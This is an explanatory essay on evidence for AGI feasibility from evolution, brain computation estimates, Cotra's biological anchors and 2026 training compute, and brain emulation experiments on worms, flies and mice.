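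Crows manage this with brains very different from those of mammals. In mammals, much of the processing behind perception and thought happens in the neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons, while birds have clusters of neurons instead. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) reports that anatomists a century ago took this difference as a sign that bird behaviour was mostly reflex.

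Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 investigated how these brains develop. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They recorded when and where the neurons of particular sensory circuits form in the embryo, and which genes are active in them. The finished circuits are similar in structure and function, but they form at different times and from different regions of the developing brain in the three animals. This suggests that the similar circuits evolved independently.

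Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared the types of brain cell in chickens, mice and reptiles. They found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, summarising recent work, notes that excitatory neurons, which make other neurons fire, have diverged much more.

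These results make it less likely that advanced cognition requires one special arrangement, such as the layered neocortex. That is encouraging for engineers, because a problem is usually easier when it has several solutions. But both studies examined how brains are built in animals such as chickens and mice, and animals with similar circuits for sight or hearing may not think in similar ways.

### What the common ancestor may have supplied

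Birds and mammals also built on features they inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes are the standard example of convergent evolution, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and many develop under the control of the same gene, *PAX6*. The common ancestor of animals with eyes already had both. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some obscure feature of the worm-like common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may similarly have made intelligence possible in all three. If that feature took extraordinary luck to evolve, we couldn't tell from how often intelligence evolved afterwards. The neuron is a candidate, since Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once.

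This is a gap in the evidence, but engineers may be able to get around it. They can examine living neurons and copy whatever matters, which is much easier than finding it by chance.

Animal intelligence may also be a dead end. Nobody can turn a chess program into a general intelligence by making it bigger, and the methods that octopus and crow brains use might have a similar limit. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, therefore leaves three possibilities open:

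- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems.
- The common ancestor happened to have an unusually extendable kind of nervous system.
- There is a hard step between the intelligence of apes, crows or octopuses and that of humans.

Fossils of human ancestors bear mainly on the last of these.

### From ape to human

Fossil skulls show how large the brains inside them were. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Its brains stayed close to the size of an ape's for the first half of that time, and most of the growth came in the second half.

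| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 400 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | About 2 million years ago | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 100,000 years ago | 950 |
| Neanderthal | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,450 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,350 |

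These volumes imply that the brain roughly tripled in 3 million years, somewhat less than the fourfold growth that *Scientific American* reported. At 25 years per generation, tripling took about 120,000 generations, with an average increase of 0.0009% per generation. That is less than a fifth of the rate that Nilsson and Pelger assumed in their deliberately pessimistic estimate for the eye. Averages can hide sudden jumps, but nothing about the overall pace requires an extraordinary explanation. The intermediate sizes also suggest that larger brains were useful at many stages, as they would be if a fairly smooth path led from ape to human.

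Brain size only partly explains human intelligence, though. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. The decisive change may have been in how the brain is organised, which skulls mostly don't show. Language is the usual candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who think it evolved gradually under natural selection, as eyes did, and others who think it arose suddenly. If language needed several genetic changes that were useless until they occurred together, it could have been extremely improbable.

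The hard-steps model limits how many improbable steps are likely to have occurred in this stage. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was completed about now. The other four could have occurred at any time in the previous 4.6 billion years, so the chance that any of them occurred within the last 6 million is about $4\times6/4600$, or half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated. But the model doesn't limit how improbable a single step could be, and Carter counted the development of the large human brain as a hard step.

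If human-level intelligence were easy to evolve from an animal like a crow or an ape, we might expect several species to have it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount that the biologist Ernst Mayr emphasized that only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. Neanderthals may have been a second, but they hardly count as an independent case because they inherited most of their brain's design from ancestors they shared with us.

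Other species may not have had time to evolve humanlike intelligence. *Homo sapiens* spread across the world within about 100,000 years, became the dominant tool-user and drove many other animals to extinction. Mills and colleagues mention the possibility that humans "pulled up the ladder" behind them in this way. A second lineage only 5 million years behind, a short delay in evolutionary terms, would have found humans already in that role. The first technological species on a planet would therefore usually find no equals there, even if intelligence were fairly easy to evolve.

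## Estimates of the computation in brains, in evolution and in machines

Researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to match a brain, or to repeat the evolution that produced one, and compare the totals with real computers to judge whether people have enough hardware for either. These estimates add to the evidence from fossils and living animals, which shows how fast brains grew and how often intelligence evolved but not whether existing hardware is sufficient.

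### Counting the signals in a brain

Carlsmith (2020) asked in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, which is a demanding standard for AGI. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He was looking for a sufficient amount, not the minimum, and illustrates the difference in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Someone who counts the bricks in the only bridge she knows may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

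Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that models the signals brain cells send each other. Events inside a cell affect the brain's performance only if they change those signals, so a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Neurons signal mainly with electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses.

A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to work out how an arriving spike affects the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The lowest and highest combinations are

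$$10^{14}\times0.1\times1=10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s}\quad\text{and}\quad10^{15}\times1\times100=10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. With about $10^{11}$ neurons, the total is again $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

This range is based on the assumptions that learning adds little computation and that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, take little computation to model. Both assumptions are uncertain, because neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and scaling up its model would imply about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could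 never redesign the brain from scratch, so a good program might need less than $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing.

### Checks from vision and physics

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. In the 1980s and 1990s Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, which takes about $10^9$ calculations a second. The whole brain is $10^3$ to $10^6$ times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain at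 $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s.

Comparing the visual cortex with image-recognition programs gives lower estimates. An efficient program can sort a photograph into one of a thousand categories with about $10^9$ FLOP, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching them would take about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count gives $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This leaves out everything else the visual cortex does, such as helping to guide movement, and nobody knows how much computation to add for that.

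According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform each second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he doubts that matching the brain would take more computation than this limit.

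He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

### Enough hardware, without the program

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, which exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s through 2025. Even $10^{21}$ FLOP/s would take 500,000 H100s, about 2.5% of that total.

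A real computer would also need enough memory and would have to move data quickly. Storing one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses takes 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store all the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Money can solve these problems. If Carlsmith is even roughly right, a shortage of hardware no longer prevents people from running a program as capable as a brain. His estimate doesn't show what that program is or whether anyone will find it.

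Engineers usually find such programs by training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about $10^{19}$, a billion times as much. The computation needed to produce a mind must therefore be estimated separately from the computation needed to run one, and it is much harder to estimate.

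### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. They started with the roughly $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time and gave each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$. That makes $10^{24}$ neurons, which they raised to $10^{25}$ to include all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Fitting a billion years into one year multiplies the required speed by a billion:

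$$10^{25}\times10^{3}\times10^{9}=10^{37}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The total depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The most detailed models Shulman and Bostrom consider take about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a total of $10^{44}$ FLOP. The coarsest treat groups of neurons as units and take about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives $10^{34}$. Shulman and Bostrom report a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low and would allow only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

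All the AI chips sold through 2025 could together perform about $4\times10^{22}$ FLOP/s, and even the corrected lower figure is 250 billion times that.

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid much of this work. Evolution selects for many traits unrelated to intelligence. It also keeps producing mutations that have killed every earlier carrier, and it doesn't use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. A population can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even if a much better one is only a few changes away. Engineers could notice this and adjust the search.

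Testing could also require less computation. The estimate covers every neuron throughout every animal's life, but a programmer may need only a short test to tell which of two candidates is better. If a creature lives for a month and a 26-second test is enough, that alone reduces the computation by a factor of 100,000.

They can't say how large the total saving would be, but suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A saving of 25 orders would reduce the requirement from $10^{37}$ FLOP/s to $10^{12}$, which a laptop can manage. A saving of 10 would leave $10^{27}$, about 25,000 times the combined speed of all those AI chips. The calculation rules out a literal rerun, but doesn't show whether a more efficient version would be impossible or easy.

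### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast "transformative AI". She defined it by its effect on the world because intelligence is harder to define. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew the amount, so she used several quantities from biology as reference points, or "anchors". The table gives their median values as reported in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The last column shows how long all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take to do each amount of computation at full speed.

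| Anchor | What it measures | FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes over a human life | $10^{27}$ | 7 hours |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that runs at the brain's speed | $10^{32}$ to $10^{37}$ | 80 years to 8 million years |
| Genome | The same, if the network has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 800 years |
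| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since neurons evolved | $10^{41}$ | 80 billion years |

A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for 30 years performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra's lifetime figure is higher because she allowed for human inventions being less efficient than biological ones.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that a typical animal was as small as a nematode worm. About $10^{21}$ such animals, each with a brain performing $10^4$ FLOP/s, for the $10^{16}$ seconds since neurons appeared, make

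$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\times10^{16}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Her total for all the brains alive at one time is $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's simplest neuron model gives a thousand times as much, because they assume about 30 times as many neurons and 30 times as much computation per neuron.

The lifetime anchor is relevant if a newborn baby's brain is like an untrained network and she learns nearly everything after birth, whereas the evolution anchor is relevant if evolution had already done most of the training before she was born.

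*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that even $10^{41}$ isn't an upper limit. Natural selection tests whole animals in their surroundings, so a full count would have to include hearts, guts and the weather as well as brains. Assuming one calculation per second for every relevant atom, the essay arrives at $10^{70}$. Its inputs multiply to about $10^{60}$, but no computer could approach either number.

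Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Do such figures constrain how people will build AI?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the whole approach. Yudkowsky imagines arguing in 1988 with Moravec, who expected strong AI in about 2010. He argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one consumes is very little help in predicting how much the other will need. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thinks Cotra's dates are too late, because he expects researchers to discover methods that make the calculation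 irrelevant long before hardware reaches the higher anchors.

Cotra's defenders could reply that even an inefficient method sets an upper limit on the computation AGI needs. If training a huge network with $10^{35}$ FLOP would produce AGI, then AGI needs no more than $10^{35}$ FLOP, and a better method would only bring it sooner. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the huge network would work, which the calculation doesn't show. Someone who thinks neural networks lack something essential has no reason to accept the limit.

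In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at the dispute and concluded that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but had badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Her estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, and she had warned that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

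The effective computation available for training, counting both hardware and algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that she expected. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Putting the observed rates into a 2023 update of her model moves its date for AGI to about 2030. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, although the new kind of AI he expected had not appeared.

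### The training runs of 2026

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI extrapolated such trends and projected that developers would have trained about 30 models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027.

Besides making training runs larger, companies have been improving existing models by training them to reason, which for a time gave similar gains with a tiny fraction of the computation, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to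 rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that these totals include the training that follows the initial run, and a commenter there guesses that the largest Claude models were exceptions that used more.

Kaplan suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that research still takes enormous amounts of computation, for experiments and for producing training data. The final run therefore uses only part of the computation needed to invent a model.

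Grok 4's training took about half as much computation as Cotra's lifetime anchor, but only one two-millionth as much as her genome anchor. A fairer comparison would adjust for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as $7\times10^{28}$ would have in 2020. That is about 70 times the lifetime anchor, but less than a thousandth of the lowest version of the neural-network anchor.

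Anyone who thinks today's models already qualify as AGI must therefore conclude that all the anchors except the lifetime one were far too high. If AGI has to do everything a person can, then passing the lifetime anchor wasn't enough. In 2022 Google's language model PaLM had already used as much computation as a brain does in 30 years at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and it couldn't do most of what a thirty-year-old can. The brain must get more from each operation, either because it learns better or because it starts with more built in.

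### A child's hundred million words

A child may hear a hundred million words by age thirteen, or about 21,000 a day. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. Reading ten trillion words aloud without a break would take about 127,000 years. Models that learn by practice can also use far more experience than a person does. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person more than 500 years at one game an hour, day and night.

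Children learn from more than words. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Even if each carried only one bit a second, a child would receive about $2\times10^{14}$ bits through one eye in ten years of waking life, which is comparable to the roughly $5\times10^{14}$ bits in the model's ten trillion words of text. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason, so the model's lack of visual input can't explain the whole gap.

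The child can also choose what to look at and can test a guess by dropping a cup or asking a question. A language model has no control over the text it receives during its main phase of training.

### Did evolution do the rest of the training?

Perhaps the comparison is unfair because it leaves out what the child inherits. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as her training, she has had far more training than any model.

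The size of the genome limits what she could have inherited. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four possible kinds, so at two bits per letter it holds about 750 megabytes. Recording just one bit for each of $10^{14}$ synapses would take more than 16,000 times as much space. She can't have inherited a finished set of connections, like the weights a network gets from training, or any knowledge of Finnish. She inherited something more like a recipe, with a rough wiring plan, rules for learning, and a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices. Researchers have tested how much an artificial network can inherit from a similarly compact code.

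A short recipe can still be very hard to find. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, yet no computer could find it by trial and error before the Sun burns out. The genome's size therefore limits how much knowledge a child can inherit through it, but not how much searching evolution had to do to find such a good learner.

If the genome is a recipe for a learner, its closest equivalent in AI is the network's design and training procedure, which human researchers supply. The model's training then corresponds to the child's life, and the model learns far more slowly than the child. Alternatively, one can treat the main training run as evolution and childhood combined, and look at what the finished model can learn from a few examples during a conversation. Models do much better by that standard, although GPT-5 didn't retain what it learned this way.

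Children show that it is possible to learn from far less data than machines now use. Engineers can do without this ability where a machine has enough text to learn from, but they will need it, or some substitute, for a machine that has to learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience.

### Twenty watts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts. At that rate, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s takes about 350 watts, or 18 times as much as a brain uses. But this ratio depends on where in Carlsmith's range the true figure falls. If a brain's work takes $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, the chip needs under 4 watts and is already more efficient than the brain. If it takes $10^{17}$, the chips need 35 kilowatts, the same power as 1,750 brains.

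Machines look worse when we compare the energy used for training. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on these chips would use about 10 gigawatt-hours even at full utilization, and real runs fall well short of that. A person's brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, some 2,000 times less. However, a developer can copy a trained model any number of times without training it again, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

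The brain's energy efficiency shows how much more efficient computers might become, but AGI doesn't have to match it to be feasible. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 35 kilowatts costs $3.50 an hour. The fifty chips that use this power would cost far more than the electricity.

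## Experiments that simulate brains or rerun selection in computers

Computers may already be fast enough to match a brain, but nobody knows what program they would need to run. Some researchers try to copy the program from nature by simulating an animal's nervous system in software. Others let programs mutate and compete, hoping that selection will find a program nobody can design.

### What an emulation needs

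A whole brain emulation has to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adds that it must do so for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write convincing new entries, but it would probably make up a memory if asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday only if she did.

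Researchers start by scanning a dead brain. They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another, because electron microscopes reveal few of the molecules involved. Researchers also need the properties of each cell, which they work out partly from recordings of living animals. They can then test the model by comparing its predictions with recordings of brain activity that they didn't use to build it, or by connecting it to a simulated body and comparing the body's movements with the animal's.

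Recording neural activity is a bottleneck. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, cell by cell. The best recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons of a small worm. Researchers can spend years mapping a preserved brain, but they can record from a living one only in short sessions and can't reach most of it if it is large. For mammals, they will have to infer what cells do from their structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

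### The worm that nobody can emulate

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons by the traditional count. Biologists published its connectome in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. The map combined pieces of five worms.

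Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of this worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but in the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons received no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags through simulated fluid towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does. But its developers had recordings to check only five neuron models individually, and they adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled a real worm's. Neither model reproduces a real worm's ability to learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

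Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data as it has so far, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

An ordinary computer can run these models, but the connectome leaves out too much information. In 2023, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one type of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. The wiring also varies between worms, and as many as 40% to 50% of the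 synaptic connections can differ between two of the same age and sex.

Landgrebe and Smith could cite the worm to support their view that nobody will ever obtain the equations for a brain. It is a fair point against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough. But biologists know, at least in part, how to make the missing measurements, and the tools are recent: the method of controlling a worm's neurons with light dates from 2005. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so forty years of slow progress represents much less effort than it might seem.

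### A fly that responds to sugar

A fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring has turned out to be a better guide to what the animal does. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version with 127,400 neurons into a working model. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage $v$ drifts back to a resting level $V_0$ unless the input $g$ from other neurons pushes it away:

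$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{g-(v-V_0)}{T},\qquad T=20\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

When a neuron in the model fires, it raises the next neuron's input if it is excitatory, or lowers it if it is inhibitory, by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. The input fades within milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage climbs 7 millivolts above rest. Shiu and colleagues set the 0.275 figure themselves and took the other numbers from earlier research. They didn't train the model on any behaviour.

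Researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain, and a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. That makes 95% of the predictions correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because so few of the neurons affect feeding. Across all 164 predictions they could test, the model was right 91% of the time. Excluding this experiment, the figure is 84%, which is probably the fairer measure.

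The most convincing result was unexpected because earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from accepting very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

Most of the failures had identifiable causes. Real neurons often fire spontaneously, but the model's are silent until something activates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. The model was also wrong about a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides. It leaves out hunger, other internal states, and direct electrical links between cells.

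In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. Nexithon also credits it with 91% accuracy in behaviour. That figure probably comes from the 164 predictions about real flies. If so, it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly's movements match a real fly's. The 2024 connectome also lacks the nerve cord, which controls a fly's legs, so other software must have turned the brain's commands into steps.

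Biologists now have a map without that gap. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the 166,700 neurons of a brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with help from AI. Only 12% of neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain, yet males and females can respond very differently to the same stimulus. An emulation with small wiring errors might therefore behave quite wrongly.

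These results support the view that computers can model neurons. Shiu and colleagues did not need exotic physics or a detailed model of each cell to predict how a fly would respond to tastes it had evolved to recognise. Nobody has yet shown that such a simple whole-brain model of a fly can reproduce learning.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest piece of mammalian brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. It makes up about 0.2% of the brain and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) combined the map with recordings of more than 70,000 neurons, made while the mouse was alive and watching videos. This makes the tissue one of very few in which scientists can compare what the cells did with how they were connected.

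*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network that learned from such recordings to predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to images, including kinds it hadn't trained on. This is an impressive simulation but not an emulation, because the network learned which responses follow which images without copying the circuit that produces them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help anyone understand brains. An engineer trying to build AGI this way wouldn't need that understanding, but would need a model of much more than vision.

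The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. Supercomputers have run networks nearly as large as the human brain, but without a human connectome to copy. These simulations show that the hardware can run networks of that size, but they provide very little evidence about whether such a network would think. Stanford researchers hope to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the twin's usefulness and feasibility.

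### How far away is a human brain?

If a human connectome took as much labour per neuron as the male fly's, it would require about 26 million years of human work. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 in the original worm project. At $100 each, the human brain's roughly $10^{11}$ neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young zebrafish's. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes. Nobody will map a human brain this way unless software does nearly all of the checking. This may happen, since recent AI methods have cut some of the most important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more.

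Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. An emulation counted only if its behavior was indistinguishable from the original's. The table gives the median year by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident of success.

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
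| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey had 312 respondents, but the response rate was only 7% among people invited from a large neuroscience conference and 12% among invited specialists in memory. It also took place in 2024, before the latest advances in AI, which could speed up the mapping. The respondents disagreed about what an emulation would have to include. About 70% thought that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, yet the median respondent gave only a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could be emulated from its structure and general knowledge of the species. The median estimate rose to 62% if recordings from the same animal were also available.

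These dates are for copying a specific person's brain, including their memories. An engineer would be satisfied with a generic brain that worked like a human one, and might get it sooner. Even so, the survey gives little reason to expect emulation to be the quickest route to AGI.

### Wiring from a short recipe

A connectome taken from an adult mixes what the animal inherited with what it learned. Evolution passes on only the genome, which in humans is far too small to store even one bit for each synapse. A full wiring list would have to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse, which takes about 37 bits per synapse in a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons. This widens the gap to around a millionfold, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives that figure as a minimum. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

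Animals are born with elaborate skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note that a spider can build a web soon after birth. They studied how a short code could specify a large network that works with little or no learning. In their approach, a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a large one, and training adjusts only the small network.

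Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, for a total of a million connections, and each neuron has a label of ten binary digits. The small network reads the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. With 50 units in its middle layer, it has 1,101 adjustable numbers, about one for every 900 connections in the network it builds. It can produce only wiring patterns that follow from the labels, not every possible wiring. Real neurons find their partners in a similar way, partly through molecules on their surfaces.

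This restriction can be useful, because a network with more constrained wiring is less likely to memorise accidental features of its training examples. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built from a compact code did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, although their wiring was far more compressible. The tasks were to determine whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and to remember a signal and detect whether a later one matched it.

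These experiments make it more plausible that a child inherits a great deal of useful structure despite her small genome. However, they use very simple tasks, and the 2026 experiment used ordinary training instead of selection to find its codes. Experiments in which programs evolve can test how easily selection finds something complicated.

### Rewards along the way

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that ran selection in a software world called Avida. Avida contains short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors. They compete for space and processing time, and a program that gets more time can copy itself faster.

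Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program earned extra processing time if it evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

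They ran the experiment for about 16,000 generations under different rules:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more different programs on average than those in the first row, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. There are about $5.6\times10^{70}$ possible programs of the original length, and without smaller rewards, selection could not favor one useless program over another for being closer to EQU.

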